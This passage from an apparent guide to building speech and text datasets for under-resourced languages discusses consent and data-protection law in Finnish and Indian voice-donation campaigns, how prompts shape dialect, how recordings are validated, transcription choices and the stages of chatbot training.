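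To do the weighing, they followed a six-step model from the Finnish data protection authority. Lindén and colleagues report the overall result and not the answer to each step, but facts from elsewhere in their account suggest how the organisers could have argued the case:

1. Is legitimate interest the most appropriate basis? The organisers had ruled out the other five.
2. Is the interest lawful, clearly stated, and a genuine and direct need? In 2019 the Language Bank had sought the views of more than 50 companies and public bodies, and a large collection of everyday speech was one of the eight priorities that emerged.
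3. Is the use of personal data necessary? Companies had little access to older collections of colloquial Finnish, and read speech is a poor substitute.
4. Does the interest outweigh the rights and interests of the speaker? Donors volunteered and mostly talked about light subjects, such as their pets.
5. What further safeguards are there? The system did not record the location of the donor's phone, and the people running the publicity could follow usage figures without having access to the speech.
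6. How will the organisers show that they acted lawfully and openly? They published a data protection policy and documented their assessment.

The fourth step is the hardest to check, because the organiser judges its own interest and the speakers take no part. The result also depends on which uses the organiser has in mind. Lindén and colleagues mention dictation and subtitling, but also software that identifies speakers or estimates their age, alertness or health from their voice. Few donors would mind the first two uses, but some might object to the others.

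The GDPR bars public authorities from relying on legitimate interest when carrying out their official tasks. Lindén and colleagues describe the University of Helsinki, the broadcaster Yle and the state company Vake as public organisations. The Finnish campaign's use of legitimate interest therefore depends on the three not having acted as public authorities when they collected speech. A ministry running its own campaign would find it harder to argue this.

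The organisers also carried out a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires when a use of data is likely to put people at high risk. They did not think the risks were very high, but did the assessment as a precaution because of the scale of the collection and the new technology. They reused most of the balance test and added a description of each stage of processing, the subcontractors, the possible recipients (some of them outside the EU) and the risks to donors. The data protection officers of the university and Yle took part. The organisers concluded that no high risk remained once their safeguards were in place.

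The organisers promised to revise the assessment if they ever needed what the GDPR calls special categories of data, which include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Using such data would have required explicit consent, so they tried not to collect it. This was difficult to guarantee because 25,000 people were talking freely during a pandemic, sometimes in answer to a question about what made them angry.

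### The "accept" button

Donors saw two documents. The shorter one described the campaign and the organisations behind it, stressed that donating was voluntary and asked donors not to reveal other people's personal data. It also explained that donors might hold copyright or other rights in their speech and would have to assign these rights as far as necessary. It ended by asking donors to accept these terms.

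The longer document was a data protection policy. It identified the organisations responsible, the purpose, the legal basis, the possible recipients, the storage period and the donor's rights, and explained how to remove a donation. It also ruled out direct marketing and automated decisions about donors.

Donors who pressed "accept" agreed to the conditions of taking part, including the transfer of rights in the recording. The organisers' legal basis for using personal data was legitimate interest, not consent, so donors could not remove that basis by withdrawing their acceptance. They would have to request deletion or object instead.

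The distinction is legally sound but easy to miss on a phone screen. The opening practice exercise may have added to the confusion by assuring donors that mainly AI researchers would use the recordings, although the organisers had designed the legal terms so that companies could use them too. This matters for the balance test because the GDPR's preamble gives weight to what people can reasonably expect.

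### What Finnish donors kept and what they lost

Finnish donors could ask the organisers to show them their data, correct it, delete it or restrict its use. They could also object to its use and complain to the data protection authority. The main right they lacked, because the campaign relied on legitimate interest rather than consent, was an unconditional right to stop the use of their data. People who consent can withdraw without giving a reason, and the organiser must then stop using the data unless it has another legal basis. Under legitimate interest, people must object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the organiser may continue if it can show compelling reasons that outweigh the objection.

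The organisers made deletion fairly simple. The system gave each donor a long random identifier, and anyone who supplied it could have their recordings deleted. This avoided the need for names and accounts, but donors who lost their identifier would struggle to show which recordings were theirs, because the system held no other.

Consent might have been less impractical than the organisers thought. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier use unlawful, so a developer would not have to defend training it had already done. CLEAR Global uses consent for its own voice platform, TWB Voice. Its *Informed consent* describes how contributors register and accept the general terms, then accept a separate form about their voice data. They may ask for deletion at any time and for information on downloads of their data. Registration makes it possible to find a person's clips, but it also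 means holding more personal data. Recordings that other people have already downloaded are hard to delete under either legal basis.

Relying on consent would also have meant that a parent had to agree on behalf of a small child. The recordings include some from donors aged ten or under, though this group gave very little speech. Under the GDPR, organisers relying on legitimate interest should give children's interests particular weight, but there is no fixed point at which a parent must agree.

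### EU proposals since the Finnish campaign

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing legitimate interest for AI into the GDPR, as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the idea in February 2026, provided that there were safeguards. But in April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that national governments opposed the new article altogether.

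The door did not stay closed. On 21 October 2026 the governments agreed on a negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), that brought the provision back. A summary on a German news site, KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), gives the main points:

- Organisations may develop and operate AI with personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent.
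- Safeguards and the right to object apply to every use of personal data for AI, whichever legal basis the organisation chooses.
- Special categories of data may be present only incidentally. An organisation that finds them must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

Commentators disagree about how much of the balance test would survive. According to KIberblick, the test would remain because it is part of the GDPR's definition of legitimate interest. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the text would make using data for AI lawful almost automatically, and that the added safeguards only repeat existing duties. KIberblick's reading follows the structure of the law more closely, but noyb has a point about practice, since an organiser that already has the legislature's approval for its purpose may put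 less effort into the six steps.

The position is not yet law. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to agree on its own position in February 2027, after which the institutions must negotiate. He reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' text, but noyb describes Germany as a supporter.

If the text became law, it would strengthen the legal basis that Finland chose. It would also give transcribers a new duty, since they are most likely to come across a remark about an illness. Another proposed article could weaken donors' position. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments kept the existing definition of personal data but added rules on pseudonymised data, meaning data stripped of direct identifiers. KIberblick explains that such data would not count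 as personal in the hands of a third party that cannot identify the person. A company that received speech clips without names might claim this exception, and donors could then not ask it to delete anything. It is unclear whether the exception can apply to a voice, which may itself identify the speaker.

The right to object also has a practical limit. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a legal commentary, points out that there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a trained model.

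### BhashaDaan's terms

India's BhashaDaan site asks for much broader permission. Bhashini's *Terms of Use* (2021), still the version online in September 2025, is more than 2,500 words long, including its privacy policy and licensing notice. Using the website counts as accepting the terms, so users don't have to press a button. If Bhashini changes the terms, continued use counts as agreeing to the new ones.

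Contributors to Bhashini release their recordings, transcripts, translations and image labels under CC0. The purpose stated in the terms is to develop speech recognition, speech synthesis, translation and text recognition for Indian languages, but CC0 allows anyone to use the material for any purpose. Recordings may also remain public after Bhashini ends a contributor's access to the site.

The terms place most of the legal risk on the volunteer. Contributors are entirely responsible for what they submit and bear all risks connected with its use after publication. Even someone who only reads a sentence aloud agrees to indemnify the government mission, which means covering its losses from any liability or claim that results from the contribution. A court might not enforce this clause against an unpaid volunteer, but few volunteers would know that.

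The treatment of personal data is inconsistent. Bhashini's position is that the site does not knowingly collect any personal information, and contributors must not include any. Yet the site stores their voices, and in some cases a cookie can link a speaker to their recordings. The terms also contain three different statements about the optional details on age group, gender and mother tongue:

- In one passage of the privacy policy, Bhashini may aggregate these details and publish them, along with the recordings and the speaker's state.
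- In another, it may publish aggregated and anonymised details but will not share any individual's.
- In the licensing notice, recordings and any demographic details are all available to the public under CC0.

A contributor cannot tell from this whether a downloaded clip will carry the label "woman, over 60, Santali". This matters most in small languages, where such a label could identify the speaker.

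Bhashini may also pass information about contributors to the government, the police or private parties if it believes, in its sole discretion, that this is necessary. Contributors can email to ask for their data to be deleted, but Bhashini may be unable to comply if it cannot tell which data is theirs. This could happen often, since contributors don't need an account and may clear their cookies. Finland's random identifier handles this problem better.

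For minors, a parent or guardian must consent and supervise. But the site does not require contributors to register or give their age group, so Bhashini has little means of knowing whether a contributor is a child.

### India's data protection law

Bhashini's privacy policy cites India's Information Technology Act of 2000 and rules from 2011, but not the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 or the Rules that followed in 2025. The 2025 Rules gave organisations 18 months to prepare for most of the new duties, so the outdated reference was not itself a breach, though it does show how much Bhashini would have to change.

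*Building an Open and Responsible Voice Technology Ecosystem*, a policy report by Kaur, Mathew and colleagues prepared with Bhashini's support, describes India's new law as centred on consent. An organisation needs valid consent for all personal data, sensitive or not, except in a few narrow cases such as state functions and medical emergencies. The law has no general equivalent of the legitimate interest on which Finland relied.

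BhashaDaan's terms fit this law poorly. The Act requires consent to be specific and informed and to involve a clear affirmative action. Recording a sentence is an action, but it does not show that the speaker knew about CC0 or the indemnity. The Act also requires withdrawing consent to be about as easy as giving it, but BhashaDaan's contributors agree by speaking and have to write an email to withdraw. Finally, the Act requires verifiable parental consent for everyone under 18, which BhashaDaan cannot verify because it never establishes anyone's age.

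The Act lets people read the request for consent in English or any of the 22 scheduled languages. This helps speakers of Dogri or Santali, but speakers of Bhili and other unscheduled languages have no right to read the request in their own language.

Bhashini could argue that it needs no consent, because it is a state body or because an exemption applies. Kaur and colleagues discuss two exemptions whose limits are unsettled.

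One exemption covers research, archiving and statistics, provided nobody uses the data to make decisions about a particular person and the organisation follows the safeguards in the Rules. It is uncertain whether this includes training AI models or commercial research. Releasing recordings under CC0 makes the exemption harder to claim, because the organiser cannot control whether recipients use them to make decisions about a speaker.

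The other exemption covers personal data that people have made public themselves. Kaur and colleagues raise it mainly for recordings taken from the web, whose publisher is often hard to identify, but it also matters for donated speech. If contributors to BhashaDaan count as having published their own voices, the Act stops protecting those recordings when the dataset is released. If Bhashini is the publisher, developers who download the clips may need their own legal basis. Kaur and colleagues ask the government for guidance on both exemptions and suggest considering a new legal ground designed for AI.

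| Question | Donate Speech, Finland | BhashaDaan, India |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for using personal data | Legitimate interest | Consent by using the site, though Bhashini denies knowingly collecting personal data |
| What contributors accept | Terms of participation and transfer of rights as far as necessary | CC0 release and an indemnity |
| Who may use the speech | Researchers and companies, for stated purposes | Anyone, for any purpose |
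| Children | Donors aged ten or under appear in the data | A parent must consent and supervise, with no check |
| How to delete a contribution | Random identifier given to the donor | Email, if Bhashini can identify the clips |

### Permission that is too narrow

An organiser can also ask for too little permission. Kaur and colleagues describe how Baidu, a Chinese technology company, recorded 9,600 speakers for its Deep Speech recogniser. A later legal review found that the speakers' agreements covered internal use but excluded public release and unrestricted commercial reuse. Going back to thousands of people for wider permission was impractical, so Baidu could not release the recordings openly.

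If finding and persuading each speaker took ten minutes, 9,600 speakers would take 1,600 hours, or 40 weeks of full-time work. Some speakers would have moved or died, and others would refuse. The organiser would have to remove their recordings and might lose the groups that were hardest to recruit.

Organisers need not follow BhashaDaan in asking for everything. They can decide before recording begins which uses they may want later, and ask about each one separately. Someone might agree to public research but refuse commercial use, or agree to speech recognition but not to speech synthesis that could imitate their voice. Organisers then have to store each answer with the recordings and respect it on release, which is more work than handling a single licence. They could also ask speakers for permission to contact them again, but holding contact details creates a privacy risk.

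### What a signed form cannot secure

A signature or a click shows that somebody agreed to a text, but is little evidence that they understood it. Gomez Ortega, Bourgeois and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Beyond data transactions*, using recordings that voice assistants make in people's homes. They cite an earlier study of 116 users, in which 52% did not know that the companies kept their recordings permanently and 56% did not know they could review them.

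In one study, 22 users of Google Assistant downloaded their recordings, explored what these revealed and had several chances to reconsider before and after donating. The donors said they understood their data better and valued what they had learned. This is modest evidence that the method works, because the group was small and reported on its own understanding. Language campaigns face the same underlying problem, since people who talk freely agree to the terms before they know what they will say. An organiser can reduce this problem by letting them listen to each recording before they submit it.

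Language and literacy are also obstacles to consent. Finland's privacy notice, for example, was in Finnish. CLEAR Global's *Human-centered technology design in humanitarian action* (2026) advises teams to explain technology through familiar concepts, in suitable languages and formats, and to consider age, gender, literacy and shared devices. When a family shares a phone, their recordings can look like one person's, and the person speaking may not be the one who accepted the terms.

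For languages with little writing, a translated form may not help because few people could read it. RSE-CEP's *Oral Consent as Workflow Step* argues that researchers should offer an oral alternative wherever they cannot assume literacy, but that a casual spoken "yes" is not enough, because they have to be able to prove the agreement and link it to the data it covers. The University of Oxford's template for oral consent suggests first asking permission to record the conversation, and recommends recording only if the study already involves it. Speech campaigns already record their speakers, so they could store a spoken explanation and answer alongside each speaker's clips with little extra work.

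A government-funded project in Bangladesh combined public meetings with individual consent when it collected about 107 hours of transcribed speech in 42 minority language varieties, most of them mainly oral. Rashid describes how the team held meetings in eight regions before the fieldwork to explain the aims, methods and intended use of the data and to hear from community leaders and members. The researchers then obtained informed consent from each speaker and from the people who checked the recordings. Before publication, they also took the finished dataset back to members of each community, who could point out errors or culturally unsuitable content.

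Unlike forms, public meetings let people ask questions together and in their own words. They can also make it harder to refuse once respected leaders have approved a project, so individual consent is still necessary. Permission from a community as a whole is a separate matter that concerns who controls the language data.

The Bangladeshi procedure was weaker after publication. The website is open to everyone, and the data include a field for the speaker's name. Rashid writes that the right to withdraw still needs attention in future phases. He also counts 77 speakers in the fieldwork but 188 speaker identities in the published text, so it is not clear how many people the consent procedure had to cover. Rengmitcha has half a dozen speakers, so taking part effectively meant agreeing to be publicly identifiable.

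India may obtain consent through local intermediaries instead of meetings. Kaur and colleagues propose paying or otherwise supporting people to translate privacy notices and ask for consent in local languages. They would work alongside "consent managers", digital services that record people's consents in one place. Intermediaries could reach people whom a website cannot, including speakers of languages outside the schedule. However, intermediaries who are paid for each person they recruit have an incentive to rush the explanation, and a neighbour may find it hard to turn them down. A fixed wage and occasional checks on what contributors have understood would reduce both problems.

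### A checklist for judging a consent text

The following questions apply to any campaign, whatever its legal basis:

1. Who is responsible for the data, and where can a contributor complain? CLEAR Global, for example, invites both complaints and requests for correction.
2. What does the button or signature mean? Contributors should be able to tell whether they are consenting to the use of personal data, licensing copyright, or both.
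3. Which uses does the permission cover? Look for explicit mention of commercial products, speech synthesis and recipients abroad, and for separate choices where these are possible.
4. Does the text explain the licence in ordinary words? "CC0" tells most people nothing, whereas "anyone may copy your voice and use it for any purpose" is clear.
5. What will appear next to the recording? Check the name, age group, gender and place, and check that different parts of the text agree.
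6. May people stop or skip a question? UNHCR's *Informed consent information sheet* (2025), a template for interviews and surveys from the UN refugee agency, lets them do either without an explanation or any consequence.
7. How can contributors withdraw, and what do they need to keep? An identifier or account is more reliable than a cookie. The text should also warn them that copies may survive.
8. Can people hear the explanation in a language they speak well, and ask someone about it?
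9. How does the organiser check a child's age and a parent's agreement?
10. Who pays if something goes wrong? A clause that makes volunteers indemnify the organiser is a bad sign.
11. What happens if the purpose changes? An organiser that treats silence or continued use as agreement has not asked.

As well as reading the consent text, an organiser can test whether it is clear by asking a few contributors, straight after they agree, to explain in their own words who will receive the recording and how they could withdraw it. If most cannot, the organiser should rewrite the explanation before recording anyone else.

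## Prompting, checking and transcribing speech

Contributors respond to a prompt, such as a sentence to read aloud, a picture to describe or a question to answer. The kind of prompt affects how formally people speak, and so which variety of the language a campaign records. Checkers then accept or reject each recording, and transcribers decide how to spell what they hear. Dialect can be lost at any of these stages, even if the campaign has recruited dialect speakers.

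### What Finnish researchers learned about reading aloud

The organisers of Finland's Donate Speech campaign avoided read speech partly because of Prosovar, an earlier project at the University of Turku. Prosovar ran from 2013 to 2015 and studied how the melody and rhythm of Finnish vary between regions and social groups. Volunteers recorded themselves through a website. Lindén and colleagues report that about 1,000 people had registered by the end of November 2015, and that 395 of them had made over 9,300 recordings.

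The researchers wanted to hear people from different regions express the same thing, so they began by asking participants to read sentences from the screen. They soon realised this could lead people to use standard Finnish, so they then showed the same phrase in two or three dialects and asked participants how they would say it themselves. But written prompts still made people self-conscious, especially when they had unlimited time to respond. Some exaggerated their dialect, while others tried to speak perfect standard Finnish.

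Tasks that gave people something else to think about worked better. Participants looked for differences between two pictures, guided a stranger across a map of an imaginary town, or described an animated video as it played. The researchers could still predict roughly what people would say, which made it easier to compare regions.

Getting people to ask questions naturally was harder, because nobody was there to answer. The researchers set up a market scene in which participants bought or sold berries while a recorded voice supplied the other half of the conversation. This was livelier, but only slightly like talking to a real person.

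Lindén and colleagues give no figures for how much dialect each task produced, so the evidence is their own judgement. It fits what the linguist William Labov described in 1972 as the observer's paradox, that linguists want to know how people talk when unobserved but can find out only by observing them. An app with no interviewer does not solve this, since people still know they are being recorded.

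### Yle's themes

The broadcaster Yle wrote around 40 light themes for Donate Speech, and the 12 most popular produced almost half of the data. They included "My dearest pet", "What makes a cosy home?", "My favourite piece of clothing", "What's infuriating?" and "What was your breakfast like?" Almost anyone can talk about these subjects without preparation, and people normally discuss them in everyday language.

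The themes also limit what people talk about. Someone describing breakfast is unlikely to mention an account number, a street address or the name of a medicine, so the developer of a telephone banking service would need other recordings. Most donations are also short, with close to 90% lasting between ten seconds and three minutes.

The organisers ruled out group conversation, although they recognised that it would have captured the back-and-forth of normal talk. If a group shared one phone, some people would sit too far from the microphone. If everyone used their own, each phone would pick up the other voices, and the system would have to match and synchronise the recordings. As a result, the Finnish data consists of people talking alone, with few of the interruptions and replies that a speech recogniser would have to handle in a meeting or a family kitchen.

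IndicVoices avoided the microphone problem by connecting two participants by phone and recording the call. The sound quality is lower, but it resembles what automated phone services receive from people without smartphones. Conversations make up 17% of the hours, short of the 25% the team wanted, because it was hard to get strangers to say anything interesting to each other. In early trials they mostly asked where the other person lived and what they did.

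### Where the IndicVoices prompts came from

Javed and colleagues describe an unusually large set of prompts for IndicVoices. In a typical session, a participant reads 20 sentences and commands, says ten keywords, answers open questions, reviews two products and acts out several scenes. Read speech makes up only 9% of the recorded hours. Each type of prompt reflects assumptions about the technology's future users.

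| Source of the prompts | Task | Assumption about users | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 9,000 sentences from Wikipedia, translated into 22 languages | Read aloud | They need encyclopaedic vocabulary and can read the language | People who cannot read the language skip the task |
| About 9,000 English requests to a home assistant, from a dataset called MASSIVE | Speak a translated command | They control lights and devices by voice | Colloquial translations that mix in English words, with Indian places, brands and dishes |
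| Templates for payments, groceries and government services, over 9,000 commands of each kind | Speak a command | They have bank accounts, shop online and use official identity numbers | Indian banks, products and welfare schemes |
| 103 scenarios about ride-hailing and food delivery | Act out a call to customer service | They live where these services operate | Transport for cattle or grain in rural areas |
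| About 2,400 open questions, with hints | Answer freely | They have something to say on the subject and will tell a stranger | Choice of subject, local hints and simpler wording |

The Wikipedia sentences supply words that rarely come up in conversation, such as "photosynthesis", but they also bring in the formal style of an encyclopaedia, which translators may make more formal still. Lau, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*, examined FLEURS, a widely used speech collection in about 100 languages that also relies on translated Wikipedia sentences. Its code for Arabic refers to Egypt, but 98.6% of the sentences are in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in education and religion, and none are in dialect. Egyptians who read them aloud therefore provide Egyptian voices but not the words they would use at home. In the collection labelled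 Cantonese, the researchers' software found no Cantonese sentences, and about 90% were in Standard Written Chinese, which is largely based on Mandarin.

IndicVoices limits this effect by asking each person to read only four Wikipedia sentences. The team told translators to write the commands as an average speaker would talk, including English words. But people still read these commands from a screen, so the wording is the translator's idea of everyday speech.

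Templates let the staff cover numbers and names with little effort. For each task, such as paying an electricity bill, they wrote four or five phrasings, replaced the names and amounts with blanks, and filled the blanks from lists. The results are sometimes odd, as in a grocery command where the customer complains that stationery delivered the day before has expired. Lau and colleagues found repetitive sentences with little meaning in several Common Voice languages and suspected that these also came from templates. The Catalan organisers say they used templates because they could not find enough copyright-free text.

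Open questions needed the most revision. "Talk about politics" was too vague, so the team wrote more personal questions with journalists, and linguists then simplified them, often using ChatGPT. In Madurai, most people asked about a tourist attraction described the same famous temple, so the team added 8 to 15 hints to each question to steer people towards less obvious answers. During trials in rural West Bengal, the team found that many participants were unfamiliar with hailing a cab, and asked instead about arranging transport for cattle or food grains. The team noticed such assumptions only after trying the prompts on participants, which is a good reason to run a trial in each kind of place.

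*AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes about 3,000 hours of speech collected in Kenya in five languages, three quarters of it unscripted. The organisers chose the subjects with a particular use in mind and devoted 40% of the collection to agriculture and food. They prepared 4,727 written prompts and 5,469 pictures. Speakers had up to 90 seconds per answer, and the organisers advised them not to repeat the question or begin with "In this photo...", because this would have filled the data with identical openings. Although a team for each language looked for culturally relevant images, staff wrote the questions in English or Swahili and then translated them for speakers of languages such as Maasai and Dholuo.

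Written prompts also exclude people who cannot read their own language. For *Huqariq* (2022), a collection of speech in Peruvian languages, speakers listened to a sentence and repeated it. People who cannot read can do this, though they may copy the pronunciation they hear. In Manipur, the IndicVoices team rewrote its text in the Latin alphabet for older participants who did not know the local script.

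### Filtering sentences before anyone reads them

Armentano-Oller and colleagues wrote a program to filter Catalan sentences for Common Voice before recording began. It removed sentences with fewer than five words or more than 18, and any sentence containing a lower-case word missing from a spelling dictionary. For literary and journalistic texts, the team also used a list of offensive or potentially upsetting words. In total, the program removed 89% of the sentences the team had gathered.

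The filter meant that the organisers had to find far more text. An hour of Catalan recordings takes about 670 sentences, so 1,000 hours without repeats would require 670,000. If only 11% pass the filter, they have to gather about 6.1 million.

The dictionary check removes misspellings and foreign words, but also dialect words that the dictionary omits. Speakers of all Catalan accents then read the same set of sentences, so a campaign can recruit many Balearic speakers and still record few Balearic words. Armentano-Oller and colleagues report that using the same sentences for everyone makes some of the readings sound unnatural, and they would like to give speakers sentences with expressions from their own region.

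### Checking the recordings

Common Voice volunteers vote on whether each clip matches its text. The volunteer Michael Maggs drafted guidelines for them in a forum thread, *Discussion of new guidelines for recording validation* (2019), and Mozilla later published guidelines on the site. Under the draft, listeners should reject even small departures from the text, such as "we're" for "we are" or a missing "the". They should allow a "margin of appreciation" for people who pronounce words differently, but reject a clip if they think the reader has never come across the word and is guessing.

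Volunteers often cannot tell an unfamiliar accent from a guess at the pronunciation. Maggs listed examples he had recently heard, including "knitting" with the k pronounced and "contained" with three syllables. Another volunteer said he would reject all but perhaps two of them, and expected someone else of the same nationality to submit a correct recording soon. Rejecting a clip is reasonable if the speaker has misread a word. But if many people from that country say the word that way, rejecting the clips removes examples that a speech recogniser needs.

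The English examples also don't suit some languages. In *Discussion of new guidelines for recording validation*, Mozilla staff acknowledged feedback that the guidelines did not reflect every language. They also told a contributor that volunteers might wrongly reject clips from people with speech disorders, because the criteria did not mention such disorders.

Background noise is acceptable if the listener can hear every word. But the Mozilla Foundation's *guidance for splinter datasets on mcv* (2023) advises that only one person should be heard speaking distinct words, because a second voice would interfere with training. This is harder for contributors in crowded homes than for those in quiet flats.

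Mozilla releases rejected Common Voice clips separately, and Ardila and colleagues explain that clips without enough votes go into a group called "other". A researcher could therefore listen to the rejected clips for accents that volunteers tend to turn down. However, *From Scarcity to Scale* notes that the official training and test sets contain only clips that volunteers have approved.

Volunteers for the Swiss German collection *SDS-200* (2022) checked a third of the recordings and accepted 88% of these. Unchecked clips also entered the dataset if volunteers had accepted more than 80% of the same speaker's checked clips. This rule efficiently removes careless contributors, but it would also exclude the unchecked clips of anyone whose recordings listeners often rejected because the dialect was unfamiliar. Developers who want to set their own rules can use the unfiltered training data.

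Volunteers generally prefer recording clips to checking them, so the Catalan organisers hired seven people, who checked nearly 500,000 clips in about two months. Paid staff can also discuss difficult cases and apply the rules consistently, but a small team may share the same idea of what counts as good Catalan.

IndicVoices relied on paid staff throughout. The local coordinators asked participants to repeat unsatisfactory answers. A central team of three to five experts per language then listened to every recording, rated it excellent, acceptable or unacceptable, and noted what was wrong with any not rated excellent. The team ended up with 23 categories of error.

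Several of these categories guard against fraud or too much help. Some coordinators had written out answers for participants to read, so the team introduced categories for scripted and unnatural speech. Others had entered a false age or gender to fill a quota, and some individuals had posed as several participants, so the team asked everyone to record a short video, which it deleted after checking. Women who did not want to appear on video could speak to a female staff member instead.

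Other categories make less sense for speech recognition. One is "factual inaccuracy", though a recogniser should transcribe false statements as faithfully as true ones. Another is "mispronunciations", which raises the same difficulty as the Common Voice rule. A third is "objectionable content", which the team added after some participants swore a good deal while describing their daily frustrations. The team used it to screen for hate speech and inappropriate language.

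Contributors might not want their outbursts published, and swear words could embarrass a company that uses the data. But angry people may swear when they call an emergency line or dictate a complaint, and a recogniser trained only on polite speech may mistranscribe the swear words or leave them out. An organiser could label recordings that contain swearing and let developers decide whether to use them, while removing hate speech and anything the speaker regrets.

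### Which language to use for numbers

*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes ten hours of isiXhosa speech that South African researchers recorded from eight speakers and released under a community licence. The speakers read passages of 90 to 120 words from a government magazine, which the organisers chose because it was easy to read fluently. Each person first submitted a sample recording, and the organisers noticed that some were reading numbers in English.

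The organisers told these readers to say the numbers in isiXhosa, so that isiXhosa numerals would appear in at least half of the dataset. They wanted to preserve features that may be disappearing as people shift towards English and mix the two languages. They found that the mixture of numerals made the data inconsistent, and now recommend setting a rule for numbers before recording begins.

There are good arguments for the instruction. Digits on a page do not show which language the reader used, so a transcript copied from the page may not match the audio. A recogniser also needs examples of isiXhosa numerals to transcribe speakers who use them, and there would be none if every reader chose English.

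The main argument against it is that the English numbers were not mistakes. Several fluent native speakers chose them without being asked, and they probably do the same when giving a price or a phone number. A recogniser trained on the corrected recordings could fail on these details, which matter most in a bank or clinic. Another objection is that the organisers gave the instruction, although the speakers knew best how they normally talk.

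I think the instruction is defensible for a small dataset of read speech that is partly meant to preserve the language, but the organisers should tell users about it, as Rajab and colleagues did.

Recording numbers in free speech as well would be better still. IndicVoices participants respond to requests such as "Tell us any 5 numbers", so they choose which language to use. If a Hindi speaker says a number in English, the transcriber keeps it in English.

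### Writing down what people said

Transcribers of everyday speech have to choose between writing what they hear and using the dictionary spelling. The Hindi word *mujhe* ("to me"), for example, often sounds like *muje* in casual speech. Writing *muje* matches the audio, but search engines and other software may not recognise the word. The standard spelling is easier for software to process but doesn't record how the person spoke.

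Javed and colleagues kept both verbatim and standardised transcripts. At level 1, transcribers write exactly what they hear and add tags for sounds such as coughing or barking. At level 2, senior reviewers change the words to their standard spellings, following rules that linguists helped to write for each of the 22 languages. About 700 people worked on the transcripts, and two reviewers checked each one.

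Many transcribers at first resisted typing non-standard spellings because they felt this betrayed the proper way of writing. If organisers do not discuss this with them, the transcripts may look verbatim but contain silent corrections.

In Finland, too, the plan was to transcribe the sounds accurately first and convert the text to standard Finnish later, so that people could search it. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025) provides a dialect transcript and a Standard German translation for each dialect recording. A minute of dialect took five to eight minutes to transcribe, compared with three to five for Standard German. At that rate, 1,000 hours of dialect would take 5,000 to 8,000 hours to transcribe, or roughly three to four and a half years for one full-time transcriber.

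Some dialects have no agreed spelling, so transcribers have to invent one. *Saar-Voice* (2026), a collection from Saarland in Germany, cites a survey in which 65% of participating dialect speakers opposed a standard spelling. An organiser who imposes one to suit software may be acting against speakers' wishes.

*The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) recommends archiving the original spelling and documenting every change, including whether it is reversible. In Gulf Arabic, for instance, changing *chinna* to *kinna* merges two sounds, so the original cannot be recovered from the standard form alone.

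Most speakers of Puno Quechua cannot write it, because schools in the Puno region of Peru teach almost entirely in Spanish. Huaman, Gamarra Lafuente and colleagues (2026), in *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua*, report that only 14.7% of the 35.3 hours of spontaneous speech had validated transcripts. They used an existing speech recogniser to transcribe another 30 hours for training. This made the new models more accurate on similar recordings, but most of the spellings in the training transcripts came from the recogniser.

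### One sentence from prompt to transcript

A Hindi speaker might say *Aho, humaae gaaon me gunniis ghar hai* ("Yes, there are nineteen houses in our village"). In textbook Hindi, this would be *Haan, humaare gaaon me unniis ghar hain*. The sentence is invented, but the non-standard forms and their treatment come from the IndicVoices rules for Hindi.

| Meaning | Level 1, as spoken | Textbook form | Level 2 | Reason |
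|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | *aho* | *haan* | *aho* | A different word, too far from the audio to replace |
| our | *humaae* | *humaare* | *humaare* | Close enough to the standard form |
| nineteen | *gunniis* | *unniis* | *unniis* | Hindi numbers take their standard spelling |
| are | *hai* | *hain* | *hain* | The nasal sound is missing |

A speaker whose everyday speech differs from textbook Hindi will probably read a textbook prompt as written, and the campaign will never record her usual words. A volunteer could submit her version of the sentence as a prompt, but a dictionary filter like the one used for Catalan would remove it. An open question about her village gives her the best chance of speaking normally, unless the coordinator writes an answer for her or she switches to textbook Hindi because she is being recorded.

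Her recording could also be rejected when it is checked. If she reads the textbook sentence on Common Voice but says *aho* out of habit, listeners should reject the clip because the word does not match the text. If she only pronounces *gunniis* differently, the result depends on whether they recognise an accent or hear a mistake. IndicVoices checkers have no fixed text to compare with a free answer, but they could still mark it as mispronounced or in the wrong language. The wrong-language label is a real possibility in India, where the census counts Bhojpuri and many other mother tongues as Hindi.

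If the recording passes, the level 1 transcript should preserve all four forms, as long as the transcriber does not correct them. Level 2 changes three and keeps *aho*. A recogniser trained on level 2 transcripts learns to output *humaare* for spoken *humaae*. This is convenient for someone dictating a letter to a government office, but less suitable for someone recording a grandparent's stories, who may want the words as spoken.

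The choice of transcript also affects how well a recogniser appears to work. A recogniser that wrote down her seven words exactly as she said them would have a WER of zero against level 1, but 43% against level 2, because three of the words would count as errors. Norwegian has the same problem because it has two official written standards. In an example from Lau and colleagues, four of the eight words differ between the two, so a perfect transcript in one standard has a WER of 50% against a reference in the other.

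## Collecting text, instructions and preference judgements

A chatbot that answers in Basque or Icelandic depends mainly on writing, which developers use at three points in its training.

General text, such as news, books and web pages, comes first and gives the model its vocabulary, grammar and facts. A model trained only on this text tends to continue a prompt instead of responding to it, so it may follow a question with more questions.

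Developers then train the model on instructions paired with good answers, such as a request for a letter to a landlord and a well-written letter. These examples teach it to respond, and they influence how long, formal and direct its answers are.

Finally, people choose between model-written answers. In one common method, developers train a second model to predict these choices by scoring answers, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. The chatbot could already have given most of these answers, but preference judgements make some of them more likely and so determine what it treats as polite, correct or acceptable.

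| Contribution | Typical quantity | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Billions of words | Vocabulary, grammar and facts |
| Instructions with answers | Thousands to millions of examples | Manner of answering |
| Preference judgements | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of choices | Which answers count as polite, correct or acceptable |

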